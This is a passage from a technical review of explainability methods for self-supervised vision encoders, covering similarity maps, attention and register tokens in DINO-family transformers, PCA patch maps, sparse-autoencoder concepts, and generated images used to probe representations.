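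FIxLIP, from Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, needs no access to the inside of the network. It hides random patches and words and fits the similarity that remains when only the set $M$ is visible:

$$s(M)\approx e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

The terms $e_{ij}$ measure what two parts contribute jointly. A picture of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens have 25,425 such pairs, so the method needs many similarity scores. To reduce computation, it encodes masked pictures and masked captions separately, then compares every picture with every caption, so a hundred of each give 10,000 scores from 200 encoder runs. Baniecki and colleagues also adjust how much the masks hide, because a picture with most of its patches missing is unlike those the network was trained on. The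 same procedure should work for two pictures, though they tested it on pictures with text.

PAIR-X produces the most readable pictures of this group, but the lines it draws between the two images need careful interpretation. Shrack, Haucke and colleagues designed it for networks that identify individual animals, for instance by a giraffe's markings (*Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability*, 2025). It connects a location in one image to a location in the other if their activations at an intermediate layer are each other's nearest match. It then ranks the connections by multiplying the two locations' separate relevance scores, and draws the top 20.

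That product can't separate the two dog-and-ball cases, because it uses only the single-image totals. A line therefore shows that two regions look alike at the chosen layer and that each matters to the score, but not that their match produced the score. In many of the 35 datasets they used, Shrack and colleagues found more plausible connections for correct pairs than for incorrect ones with the same similarity. This helps a biologist check a match, but it also means the lines contain information that the score lacks.

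### Methods designed for contrastive networks

Sammani and colleagues developed their methods for self-supervised networks from the start. They studied two sizes of SimCLRv2 (a later version of SimCLR), Barlow Twins, SimSiam and MoCo v3 (a version of MoCo with a vision transformer). For each, they explained the cosine similarity of two images, either two views of one photograph or two different photographs.

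Conditional occlusion applies ordinary occlusion to the first image, using its similarity to the intact second image as the score, and then swaps their roles. In many of their examples, this highlights the background. One likely reason is that the covered patch is itself a difference between the images. Covering some empty sky adds a shape that the other image doesn't have, which can lower the similarity even if the sky was unimportant.

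Pairwise occlusion erases rectangles from both images, passes the resulting scores through a softmax, and gives every pixel in a rectangle the same value. The maps put less weight on the background and take about a quarter of the time to compute, but they are blocky.

Averaged Transforms gradually increases the strength of an augmentation, such as a colour distortion, to create a series of pictures between an image and its augmented copy. It computes the gradient of the similarity with respect to the pixels at each strength, then averages the gradients.

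Using more than one strength helps because cosine similarity reaches its maximum of 1 when the two images are identical, and the gradient at a maximum is zero. A network that has learned to ignore a colour change will give almost the same output for two views that differ only in colour, so a gradient map of that pair may be mostly noise. Averaging over the series makes the map less dependent on one uninformative point.

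When gradient times input is applied to a cosine similarity, the scores always add up to zero if the network has no bias terms, because multiplying a representation by a constant leaves its cosine similarity unchanged. Suppose the encoder returns its input unchanged, the image is (1, 2) and the partner is (1, 1). The similarity is 0.95, but the two pixels score 0.13 and −0.13. The second score is negative because raising that pixel's value would turn the representation away from the partner's direction. Nishankar and colleagues avoid this cancellation in HiLRP by treating the lengths of the representations as constants, which gives scores of 0.32 and 0.63. Both versions are legitimate. The scores that cancel show what would make the images more or less alike, while those with constant lengths show how the existing similarity divides among the pixels.

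Interaction-CAM extends Grad-CAM. For each channel $k$ it multiplies the average activations in the two images, so that a channel counts only if both images activate it. It also measures how well the channel's gradients in one image agree with those in the other:

$$j^k=\bar A_1^k\,\bar A_2^k,\qquad G^{kl}=\sum_p\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{1,p}}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^l_{2,p}},\qquad g_1^k=\max_l G^{kl}$$

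The map for the first image is then $\sum_k\max(0,\,j^kg_1^k)\,A_1^k$, and the second image's map has the same form. Sammani and colleagues also tried a maximum and an attention-weighted average instead of the plain average.

They argue that applying Grad-CAM to a similarity treats each image independently. This overstates the problem, because the gradient for the first image already depends on the second. If the encoder averages its last layer and the score is the inner product, Grad-CAM weights each channel in proportion to the second image's value for that channel. The map is then Stylianou and colleagues' decomposition with any negative values removed.

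In the same simple case, if channel $k$ contributes $c_k=h_kh'_k$ to the inner product, the decomposition gives it a total weight of $c_k$ in the map, while the extra terms in Interaction-CAM make its weight proportional to $c_k^2$. With representations of (3, 1) and (1, 1), the first channel supplies 75% of the similarity but gets 90% of the map. Interaction-CAM therefore exaggerates the strongest match, which may be why its pictures look more focused on a few shared features, but its map no longer divides the score into its actual parts.

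### What the maps showed

Sammani and colleagues report three main findings about SimCLRv2. They acknowledge that these rest on inspecting maps by eye.

The first concerns texture. They gathered 50 pairs of images that showed different objects with a common texture, such as a tiger and a striped cat, and judged that texture explained the similarity in 64% of them. The tiger and cat pairs had similarities of about 0.7. But they chose these pairs for their shared texture, so the 64% can't be used to estimate how often the network relies on texture in general. Comparing these pairs with ones that share a shape but not a texture would have been more informative.

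A heat map also can't separate features that occupy the same pixels, such as a tiger's stripes and its orange fur. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, try to separate such features by editing the representation instead of the picture. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few learned directions, or concepts. They subtract one concept from one image's representation and measure the fall in similarity, then do the same for the other image and add the two falls.

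For a striped shirt and a striped blouse in DINOv3, a later version of DINO, the most important concept responded to stripes. Others responded to necklines and to the contrast between a garment and its background. Roberts and colleagues tested six networks and found that a linear formula could predict the cosine similarity from the concept scores with an $R^2$ of 0.94, against 0.74 for scores from gradients. But they also prove that when the concepts reconstruct the representations perfectly and the similarity is an inner product, the scores add up to exactly twice the similarity. A good linear prediction is therefore almost guaranteed, and it doesn't show that people have named the concepts correctly.

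Sammani and colleagues also blurred and darkened 50 image pairs and found that 94% of the maps highlighted nothing meaningful. They concluded that combining these augmentations harms the network and that developers should reconsider the brightness changes in the colour distortion.

The maps are weak evidence for that conclusion. The examples shown have similarities below 0.5, and when two views barely match, a scattered map may be the correct explanation. A hard pair also doesn't necessarily harm training. Sammani and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper that blur helps a network learn invariance by creating more challenging examples. Testing the conclusion would require training without the augmentation. In the closest experiment, Chen and colleagues found that stronger colour distortion helped SimCLR, but they didn't vary brightness on its own.

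The third finding is that the networks appeared invariant to rotations, which were not among their training augmentations. Sammani and colleagues inferred this from how maps of rotated pairs scored on removal tests. Those scores also depend on the quality of the map and on how similar the images were to begin with, so they measure invariance only indirectly.

Eberle and colleagues used a more direct measure, dividing the average similarity of transformed pairs by the average similarity of all pairs. For neighbouring video frames, the ratio in VGG-16 rose from 2.30 at an early layer to 4.00 at the last. A pair map can help to explain a high ratio. In two pairs of historical illustrations that differed by a rotation, BiLRP traced most of the similarity to parts that hadn't moved, at the centre or the border. A network can therefore have a high ratio for rotated pictures without recognising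 the rotated content. The springer spaniel from the previous section, which became a "llama" when Lin and colleagues turned it on its side, is another reason to doubt that SimCLR is fully invariant to rotation.

### How close is this to explaining the pretext task?

These maps reflect training more closely than single-image maps do, because the network learned by comparing views and the maps explain a comparison. Sammani and colleagues also include the projection head because, they argue, it is the part that learns invariance. The contrastive loss applies to the head's output, so a map made without the head would explain a similarity that training never used. However, the head removes some information that the encoder keeps, so a map made through it may miss features that matter when someone reuses the encoder.

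The views only partly match those used in training. Sammani and colleagues compared nine transformations, including colour distortion, blur, flips and four rotations, but not cropping, which is central to SimCLR.

A larger omission is the other images in the batch. As Uelwer and colleagues explain, contrastive methods push unrelated images apart to prevent the network from giving every image the same representation. A network that had collapsed in this way would still give every pair a perfect similarity score. SimCLR's loss is a form of InfoNCE, which *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) describes as the standard contrastive objective. If the partner has similarity $s^{+}$ and softmax probability $p^{+}$, and wrong answer $n$ has $s_n$ and $p_n$, then

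$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial s^{+}}=-\frac{1-p^{+}}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial s_n}=\frac{p_n}{\tau}$$

*HALvest-Contrastive* (2024), a paper on identifying who wrote a text, derives the second formula and points out that a single dominant wrong answer can account for nearly all of the gradient from the wrong answers.

Suppose the partner's similarity is 0.9 and $\tau$ is 0.1. If two wrong answers have similarities of 0.2 and 0.1, the partner's probability is 99.9% and the pair has almost no effect on the weights. If the first wrong answer's similarity is 0.85 instead, the partner's probability drops to 62% and the pull towards the partner is about 300 times stronger. A map of the matching pair is the same in both cases.

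One could explain the loss instead of the similarity. A gradient method would then produce a weighted combination of the maps for all the pairs. In the second case, the partner's map would have a weight of 3.78 and the close rival's −3.77. If all three images showed grass, the grass would largely cancel out, leaving whatever distinguishes the partner from the rival. Lin and colleagues similarly subtract the similarity to a foil, but they weight every foil picture equally, whereas the loss gives more weight to the most confusing ones.

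Some of the networks aren't trained on cosine similarity. Barlow Twins correlates each output unit across a batch, and adding a constant to a unit's outputs doesn't change a correlation. Two images with outputs of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have a cosine similarity of −1. Adding 10 to every output makes them (11, 9) and (9, 11), which raises the similarity to 0.98 but leaves the Barlow Twins loss the same. Sammani and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may be why Interaction-CAM helped less with Barlow Twins. The mismatch is milder in MoCo v3, which compares the outputs of two slightly different networks, one with an extra prediction head and the other a running average of the first.

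Nishankar and colleagues claim more than Sammani and colleagues. They use HiLRP to explain the similarity between an image and its mirror image, measured at the encoder's output, and call this "a probe of the pretraining objective itself". Mirror images are a small part of most of these objectives, and the score leaves out the negatives and the projection head. They also compared six vision transformers with different pretraining on 30 images, and concluded that the objective, rather than the architecture, determines which evidence a network uses. Because all six had the same basic architecture, the comparison can show that pretraining matters but not that it matters more than architecture. Public networks like these can also differ in their training data and augmentations.

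Finally, nearly all of these maps use the finished network, although they are supposed to explain how it learned. Stylianou and colleagues also made maps during training. Their landmark network was matching skylines after 5,000 steps, while their hotel network didn't settle on headboards until about 50,000. Those networks learned from labels, and the maps covered only a few pictures, but the same approach would work with SimCLR checkpoints.

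## What do attention maps, patch maps and learned concepts show in self-supervised transformers?

A vision transformer computes a weight and a vector for every region of an image. Researchers can display either one directly, without labels, gradients or a second image, and without first choosing a number to explain. Most published visualisations of DINO and its successors are of this kind. It is less clear whether a bright or coloured region in them carries any information about the part of the image it covers.

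### How to read an attention map

The small transformer in Caron and colleagues' experiments turns each 16-by-16-pixel patch of a 224-pixel picture into a vector of 384 numbers, known as a token. The 196 patch tokens and the class token then pass through 12 blocks, each with six attention heads. A head computes three shorter vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update the class token, it compares the class token's query $q$ with the key $k_p$ of every token $p$:

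$$a_p=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_p/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{p'}\exp(q\cdot k_{p'}/\sqrt d)}$$

where $d$ is the length of these vectors, here 64. The head then returns the average of the values, weighted by $a_p$. DINO's attention maps show the class token's weights in the last block, so each head produces one 14-by-14 picture. For a finer grid, Caron and colleagues used 480-pixel pictures and 8-pixel patches, which give 60 by 60 weights.

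A patch with a large attention weight doesn't necessarily contribute much to a head's output. Suppose a head gives a sky patch a weight of 0.6 and a dog patch 0.4, and their value vectors are (0, 0) and (5, 0). The output is (2, 0), which comes entirely from the dog patch, even though the attention map is brighter on the sky. In a 12-block transformer, the tokens have already exchanged information eleven times before the last block, so the token at a sky patch may hold information about much more than sky.

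### Do DINO's attention maps segment objects?

Caron and colleagues concluded that self-supervised transformers contain "explicit information about the semantic segmentation of an image", which emerges less clearly in transformers trained with labels and in convolutional networks. In their examples, different attention heads picked out different objects, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes.

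To measure this, they kept the brightest part of each map, up to 60% of its total weight, as a mask and compared it with the hand-drawn object outlines in the VOC images. The score is the area the mask and the object share, divided by the total area that either one covers. They used the best attention head for each network.

| Training of the small transformer | Overlap with objects |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 22.0% |
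| Labels | 27.3% |
| DINO | 45.9% |
| DINO without small crops | 45.1% |
| MoCo v2 | 46.3% |
| SwAV | 46.8% |
| BYOL | 47.8% |

The score for random weights is about what evenly spread attention would give. If an object fills a quarter of the picture and the mask is a random 60% of it, they share 15% of the picture and together cover 70%, for a score of 21%. The network trained with labels does only slightly better than that. (An appendix gives the same scores for a threshold of 80%, so one of the two percentages is presumably a slip.)

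The last three rows show that the effect isn't specific to DINO, as Caron and colleagues acknowledge. It may not be specific to self-supervision either. *Teaching Matters* (2022) measured the overlap at every layer and found that networks trained with labels or captions fell far behind self-supervised ones mainly in the later layers, and were more comparable in the early and middle layers. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) obtained segmentation in the attention maps of a differently designed transformer trained with labels. So self-supervision makes a large difference to the last layer of a standard transformer, but it isn't necessary for this kind of map.

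A network also scores lower if it concentrates on part of an object. If all the attention fell on a dog's face, and the face made up a fifth of the dog, the overlap would be at most 20%, even with no attention on the background. A classifier trained with labels might well concentrate on the face, since that is often enough to identify a dog.

No class is used to make these maps, so they are not class-specific in the sense used for heat maps, although Caron and colleagues describe the features behind them as "class-specific". The maps may mostly show what stands out in the image. *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (2021) made maps from the query of a single patch instead of the class token, and found that DINO's attention tended to fall on the foreground object even when the chosen patch was in the background.

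### Bright patches with little in them

DINOv2, DINO's successor, was trained on far more images and also learned to predict hidden patches. It is better than DINO at many tasks, but its attention maps have bright spots scattered over empty background. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced these spots to tokens with roughly ten times the usual norm, or length. These tokens made up 2.37% of the total in the largest DINOv2 network. They appeared on patches that looked very similar to their neighbours, such as plain background.

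Darcet and colleagues then trained probes on single tokens to find out what these high-norm tokens contained.

| What the probe predicted | Normal token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Aircraft model (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Car model (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The high-norm tokens hold less information about their own patch than other tokens do, and far more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network reuses uninformative patches to store global information. If so, a bright spot over the sky in an attention map would have little to do with what that patch shows.

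To test this, they retrained the networks with extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and are discarded at the end. The high-norm patches disappeared. On the aircraft task, a probe on a register reached 71.1%, close to the 73.3% for a high-norm patch in the same kind of network without registers, so the registers seem to have taken over that role. This is stronger evidence than the maps alone, because it comes from changing the network and retraining it.

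Registers also helped LOST, an algorithm that uses patch features to draw a box around an object without labels. For DINOv2, the share of VOC 2007 pictures in which the box matched an object rose from 35.3% to 55.4%, still below the original DINO's 61.9%. For OpenCLIP, which learns from captions, registers slightly lowered the share, from 38.8% to 37.1%. OpenCLIP's high-norm patches were visible in its keys and queries but not in its value vectors, which LOST used. This resembles the sky-and-dog example, in which a patch gets a large weight but adds almost nothing to the output.

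Darcet and colleagues say they could not fully determine which aspects of training produce these high-norm tokens. In DINOv2, the tokens emerged after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of six network sizes. Darcet and colleagues call DINO an exception among modern transformers because it lacks the tokens, but the DINO network they tested was of a size at which DINOv2 had none either. Size can't be the whole explanation, since OpenCLIP and a network trained with labels had the tokens at that size.

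Later work has located the mechanism inside the trained network. *SINDER* (2024) limited how strongly DINOv2's weight matrices can stretch a vector, which reduced the number of defective patches, but too tight a limit damaged the rest of the map. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) found a small set of neurons that create the high-norm tokens. Redirecting those neurons' activity to an extra, untrained token had much the same effect as registers, without retraining. Both results concern how a trained network produces these tokens, not why it learned to produce them.

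The definition of a high-norm token matters when comparing networks. Darcet and colleagues chose by hand a cutoff between two separate groups of norms. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines high-norm tokens as those with the top 2% of norms in each model. This rule is easier to apply, but it always labels 2% of a network's tokens as outliers, so a further comparison is needed to show that they behave differently from the rest.

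### Why the colours depend on the other pictures

Patch maps display the tokens themselves. Each token has hundreds of coordinates, so researchers usually use principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce them to three, one for each colour on a screen. PCA finds the direction along which the tokens vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. A token's values along the first three directions set the amounts of red, green and blue in its patch.

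The result depends on which tokens go into the analysis. Suppose tokens have two coordinates, with grass at (−3, 0), a dog's head at (3, 1) and its body at (3, −1). A wide shot contains two patches of grass, one of head and one of body. A close-up contains two of head and two of body. The first component gives these scores:

| Patch | Wide shot alone | Close-up alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
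| Grass | −3 | none in picture | −4.5 |
| Head | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Body | 3 | −1 | 1.5 |

The head and body have the same colour in the wide shot and opposite colours in the close-up, though their tokens haven't changed. *DINO-Tok* (2025) reports something similar in a real DINO network. Channel 755 dominated the analysis of a photograph containing a ruler, while channel 616 dominated in a crop around an eye and channel 219 in a crop around a finger.

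Colours in patch maps can be compared between images only if the images are analysed together. *DINOv2* (2023) analysed the patches of all its displayed images together, and the resulting components matched parts of objects across images of the same category. Many other maps are made by analysing each image separately.

PCA also leaves arbitrary the sign of each component and which component is shown as red, green or blue. With eight choices of sign and six of colour, every map has 48 possible versions. *DINOv3* (2025) reports trying them all and showing "the visually most compelling one". This choice doesn't change the underlying scores, but it makes it risky to compare networks by how attractive their maps look. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) uses a more principled rule, choosing the colour order and signs that best match a reference network's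 map of the same picture.

High-norm tokens can also distort these maps. If 2% of tokens are ten times as long as the rest, they account for about two thirds of the total squared length (0.02 × 100 = 2, against 0.98 for the others). Unless the tokens are rescaled first, the leading component may do little more than separate the outliers from the other tokens.

### Smoothness, position and noise

Patch maps often show smooth areas of colour that follow the outlines of objects. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this smoothness in DINOv2 merely reflects the position information that a transformer adds to every patch. They trained linear decoders to recover each token's position at every layer, then removed the directions these decoders used, and the maps stayed smooth. In single pictures, position was most closely related to the third and fifth components,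 so a gradual shift in the colour used for the third component may reflect a patch's position rather than its content.

They conclude that the smoothness reflects structure in the tokens, because a linear method like PCA can't create it. That seems right, but that structure need not come from the picture. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) fed networks white noise, which contains no objects. In DINOv3, the leading directions of the response were smooth waves across the image. The paper also ran TokenCut, another algorithm that finds an object from patch features, on 50 different noise images. With features from DINOv2 and DINOv3, TokenCut gave a box that did not depend on the input, while the boxes from DINO's features were scattered.

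The pattern also affects real photographs. With the raw features of DINOv2 and DINOv3, object discovery missed the object and returned a box along two edges of the picture in 34–58% of VOC 2007 images. The paper's correction reduced this to 3–17%. A map of white noise is therefore a useful control for any patch map.

### Comparing DINO with masked autoencoders

In *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of shifting colours by sorting the patches of many images into a common set of clusters. They did this for the keys, queries, values and output tokens of ten networks. In the keys of a masked autoencoder, the bottom-left corner of every picture fell into the same cluster, whatever the picture showed. This effect was much weaker in DINO's keys.

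Yu and colleagues measured how much the clusters depend on position by dividing the information that position gives about the cluster, $I(P;C)$, by the total uncertainty about the cluster, $H(C)$. The ratio is 1 if the left half of every picture is in one cluster and the right half in another, and 0 if every location is equally likely to be in either cluster. Human labels score above 0 because sky is usually at the top and people are often near the middle, so the researchers used the labels as a reference. The keys of all the networks that had learned to predict hidden patches, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, scored higher than the labels. This makes sense if filling in a hidden patch requires keeping track of where it is.

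*Teaching Matters* found that a masked autoencoder's attention maps overlapped objects about as well as DINO's. Clustering the keys can still make it look as if masked autoencoders represent location and DINO represents objects, because clustering follows whatever varies most in the keys. Attention depends on how the keys line up with a particular query, so a large position signal can dominate the clusters and leave the attention map almost unaffected.

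In *Which Direction to Choose?*, Kaltampanidis, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2025) looked for information that such clusters might miss. They classified frozen tokens in two ways, by their cosine similarity to a typical example and by a learned linear boundary. The boundary worked better in most experiments, so cosine similarity can underestimate how separable objects are. For segmentation, the masked autoencoder did worse than DINO, but in some respects the gap was smaller than they had expected. The masked autoencoder had about four times as many parameters as DINO and used larger patches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretext task.

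### Rewriting tokens as concepts

Three colours can't show most of what a token contains. The sparse autoencoders that Roberts and colleagues used on whole representations can also be trained on single tokens, with a large dictionary of items, or concepts. If the rows of $A$ are tokens, the rows of $D$ are dictionary items and $Z$ holds the amounts, training looks for

$$\min_{Z,D}\|A-ZD\|^2\quad\text{with } Z\ge 0 \text{ and at most } k \text{ non-zero amounts per token}$$

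A concept map shows how much of one learned concept is present at each patch. Fel and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,000 concepts on a DINOv2 network with four registers, using 1.4 million ImageNet images. The dictionary allowed eight concepts per token and accounted for over 88% of the variation in the tokens. They required every concept to be a weighted average of real activations, which makes the results more stable than those of ordinary sparse autoencoders, which tend to find different concepts from one training run to the next.

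Different sets of concepts can reconstruct the same activations perfectly. Suppose a token for a brown dog is (1, 1). It can be described exactly with two dictionary items, "brown" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1), or with a single "brown dog" item at (1, 1). If brown dogs are common, requiring few items per token favours the single item, though the network may well handle colour and species separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which assuming that concepts are independent breaks up a visual concept. The decomposition method also matters. On the same DINOv3 activations, *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders matched human-labelled concepts better than PCA or clustering on almost every measure.

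To find out which concepts serve which tasks, Fel and colleagues used linear probes. A probe with weights $W$ computes $AW^\top\approx Z(DW^\top)$, so each concept's importance is its average amount multiplied by its alignment with the probe. They found that:

- Classification draws on a wide range of concepts. Fel and colleagues point out that this probably reflects how many outputs the classifier has.
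- Segmentation relies on concepts that follow the edges of objects, which was true of all the top 50.
- Depth estimation relies on three main groups of concepts, which respond to perspective lines, to shadows, and to changes in texture or sharpness. Many concepts respond to a mixture of these.

Hundreds of concepts appeared only on the registers. They seemed to track properties of the whole scene, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style, which fits Darcet and colleagues' account of what registers store. Only one concept was exclusive to the class token.

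Fel and colleagues themselves doubt that a list of separate directions is the right description. Some concepts came in nearly opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts, and three were active across the whole dataset and encoded position. They suggest instead that a token is a sum of several mixtures, each blending a few typical examples. The architecture could produce this structure, because each attention head returns a weighted average of values and the heads' outputs are then added together. They say their evidence is compatible with this idea but doesn't prove it.

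### The concept that avoids the object

For several ImageNet classes, one of the three most important concepts was a type that Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere". In a picture of a rabbit, such a concept activates over most of the background but not on the rabbit. The activation disappears when the rabbit is removed, so the concept isn't a background detector.

They tested this by applying RISE, the random-mask method that RELAX adapts, to the strength of the concept, running the network 8,000 times for each map. The rabbit mattered most. The two maps of the concept highlight opposite parts of the picture because the activation map shows where the concept fires, while the masking map shows what makes it fire.

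Anyone who saw only the activation map would probably conclude that the classifier relies on grass, and might report a shortcut that doesn't exist. People usually read such a map by assuming that the activation at a location describes that part of the image. Methods such as Grad-CAM and LaFAM rely on the same assumption when they stretch a late layer's grid over the image. This assumption is a reasonable approximation in many convolutional networks, but in transformers, attention can carry information from any patch to any other in a single step.

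Fel and colleagues interpret the concept as a kind of logic, meaning "the object exists, but not here". The dictionary could also produce this pattern from a simpler signal. Suppose the network adds the same "rabbit in picture" signal to every patch. A background token is (1, 0), and a fur token, which has the same signal plus fur, is (1, 2). If the dictionary has one item at (1, 0) and another at (1, 2), the shortest description of a fur token uses only the second item. The first item then fires everywhere except on the rabbit, even though its signal is present there too. Removing the rabbit would also stop the first item from firing, so the masking test can't distinguish the two explanations. Measuring the signal directly in the raw tokens would be a better test.

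The importance score also favours widespread concepts. A concept that fires with strength 1 on 200 of 256 patches and has an alignment of 0.1 is as important as one that fires with strength 5 on four patches and has an alignment of 1. That is fair for the paper's classifier, which averages all the patches, but a probe on the class token alone might rank the concepts differently. If the probe was trained with cross-entropy, the arbitrary shift in its weights discussed earlier could also change the ranking within a class.

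### Putting names to concepts

People usually name a concept by looking at the pictures that activate it most, and researchers now often have a language model do this. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, compared this with another method. They gave a vision-language model a blank white image, added one concept's vector to the image encoder's activations at every position, and asked the model to describe what it saw.

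The two methods disagreed most often about backgrounds. Birds tend to sit on branches, so the top pictures for a branch concept may all contain birds. Among the 300 concepts with the largest differences in InternVL3, one of the two models studied, naming concepts from top pictures overlaid with a heat map mislabelled 125 background concepts as animals. Hiding everything except the active patches reduced this to 19.

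Steering was not better overall. Ferrando and colleagues generated pictures from each name and measured how often these activated the concept more than a random picture did. On the other model, Gemma 3, names from steering scored 67.5%, names from top pictures with a heat map scored 79.1%, and names from a combination of the two scored 83.8%. An Elsewhere concept would complicate the comparison, because "rabbit" would be a good name for what activates it, but hiding the inactive patches would remove the rabbit. Steering also needs an encoder already connected to a language model, which DINO is not.

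An expert may want an explanation in the terms of their field. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) explain the identification of a bee with rules such as "green head and thorax, and no fuzzy body". They train a separate predictor for each concept on labelled pictures, using features from a pretrained encoder, and choose the rule that best fits the predictions. They state that the rule does not reconstruct the classifier's own decision process. They also highlight the patch whose removal most lowers a concept predictor's score, which can show where the green thorax is even if the classifier never used that concept.

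## Can images generated from a representation show what it keeps and discards?

Generated images can, in principle, separate features that occupy the same pixels, such as a tiger's stripes and its orange fur, which a heat map cannot do. If every image generated from a representation has stripes, but the fur is orange in some and grey in others, the representation probably records the pattern and not the colour.

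Activation maximisation searches for an image that excites one unit. Feature inversion searches for an image with the same representation as a real picture. A representation-conditioned diffusion model (RCDM) learns to produce many such images. Researchers have learned the most about self-supervised encoders from RCDM, but it adds a second network whose effects on the images are easy to mistake for the encoder's.

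### Exciting a single unit

Activation maximisation usually starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise a chosen activation $a(x)$:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\big[a(x)-\lambda R(x)\big]$$

The term $R$ penalises images that look unnatural. Since the method needs no labels, it works on any unit in a SimCLR encoder. It can also target a direction in a layer's activations, as in *Probing the Probes* (2025). That paper reports that maximising alone often produces fine-grained artefacts like those in adversarial examples (pictures altered to fool a network). A common remedy is to transform the image randomly after each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up.

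In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether images generated by activation maximisation reflect how a unit responds to real photographs. They first built networks in which the images are misleading. To Inception-V1, a convolutional classifier, they added a detector that distinguished photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. One altered unit responded to feathers in photographs but to donuts in synthetic images, so activation maximisation produced an image of a donut. Altering the whole last layer in this way reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

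Such a circuit is unlikely to arise by accident, so they also examined an unaltered Inception-V1. They compared the activations from a class's synthetic image with those from real photographs of the class. On their scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthetic images scored near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, then rose. They conclude that the synthetic images don't explain how the network processes photographs. A synthetic image might still show correctly what a late unit detects.

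Activation maximisation also has a mathematical problem, because knowing a function's maximum reveals little about its other values. Suppose an image has two pixels between 0 and 1, and a unit computes $ax_1+(1-a)x_2$. For any $a$ between 0 and 1, the unit's activation is highest for the image (1, 1), at 1, and lowest for (0, 0), at 0. Its response to (1, 0) is $a$, which could be anything in between. Geirhos and colleagues prove similar results for general neural networks and several simpler kinds of function, but these are worst-case results and don't establish that the images mislead about a typical trained unit. The researchers advise using activation maximisation to explore ideas, not to confirm them, and also looking at real pictures that excite the unit.

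Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) address part of the problem in *VITAL*, though they don't present their method as a reply. They adjust the image until the activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real reference pictures, rather than maximising the activation. For a ResNet-50, CLIP recognised the intended class in 66.6% of their images, compared with 12.9% for MACO, an earlier method, and 69.1% for real photographs. Some of that realism must come from the reference pictures. Matching real activations should also almost automatically improve an image's score on Geirhos and colleagues' comparison, at least in the matched layers, so a good score there would be weaker evidence than usual.

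All of these tests used networks trained with labels, mostly on units whose class was known. A unit in a self-supervised encoder has no class name to check the image against, and one unit shows little about what the whole representation keeps.

### Inverting a whole representation

Feature inversion starts with a real picture $x_0$ and searches for another image with the same activations:

$$x^*=\arg\min_x\;\|f(x)-f(x_0)\|^2+\lambda R(x)$$

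Details that the encoder $f$ discards can change without affecting the representation, so in a generated image they often come from the starting point or the penalty $R$. Suppose the encoder adds two pixels together and the picture is (4, 1), so its representation is 5. A search that starts at (0, 0), with no penalty, raises both pixels equally and stops at (2.5, 2.5). This image matches the representation, as would (1, 4) or (3, 2), but its pixels are equal because of the search.

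Another version replaces the penalty with a deep image prior. An untrained convolutional network generates the image, and the search adjusts that network's weights instead of the pixels, which favours natural-looking results. Each search still usually produces only one image, so it's hard to tell which of its details the representation requires.

### Sampling many images from one representation

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and can then turn pure noise into a picture step by step. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, also feed the model the representation of the original picture. With $\epsilon$ for the added noise and $g$ for the diffusion model, training minimises

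$$\|g(x+\epsilon,\;f(x))-\epsilon\|$$

The encoder stays frozen, and each encoder or layer studied needs its own RCDM. Running the RCDM from different noise produces different images for the same representation.

We can infer that the representation keeps whatever stays constant across the samples and discards whatever varies. In the two-pixel example, the samples might be (4, 1), (2, 3) and (1, 4). The individual pixels vary but their sum is always 5, which correctly shows that the encoder keeps the sum and not the individual values.

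With real photographs, the rule can fail even if the generator is perfect. An ideal generator would draw from all natural pictures that have the same representation, so it would also reproduce whatever those pictures tend to share. Suppose a representation records only "camel", and 95% of the camel photographs in the training set show sand. Seven samples would then have about a 70% chance of all showing sand, although the representation contains nothing about the background beyond what the camel implies. To check for this, one can start from a photograph of a camel on grass instead. If the samples still show sand, the sand comes from the generator.

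Bordes and colleagues checked that their samples fit the representation. They encoded each sample again and ranked 50,000 validation pictures by how close their representations were to the sample's. The picture the sample was generated from had a mean rank of 1.00 for DINO and Barlow Twins, 1.16 for SimCLR and 5.65 for a network trained with labels. So the samples for self-supervised encoders usually fit the representation, but the test doesn't measure whether they cover the full range of pictures that fit it. A generator that returned the same matching picture every time would get a perfect rank, and every detail of that picture would seem to be encoded.

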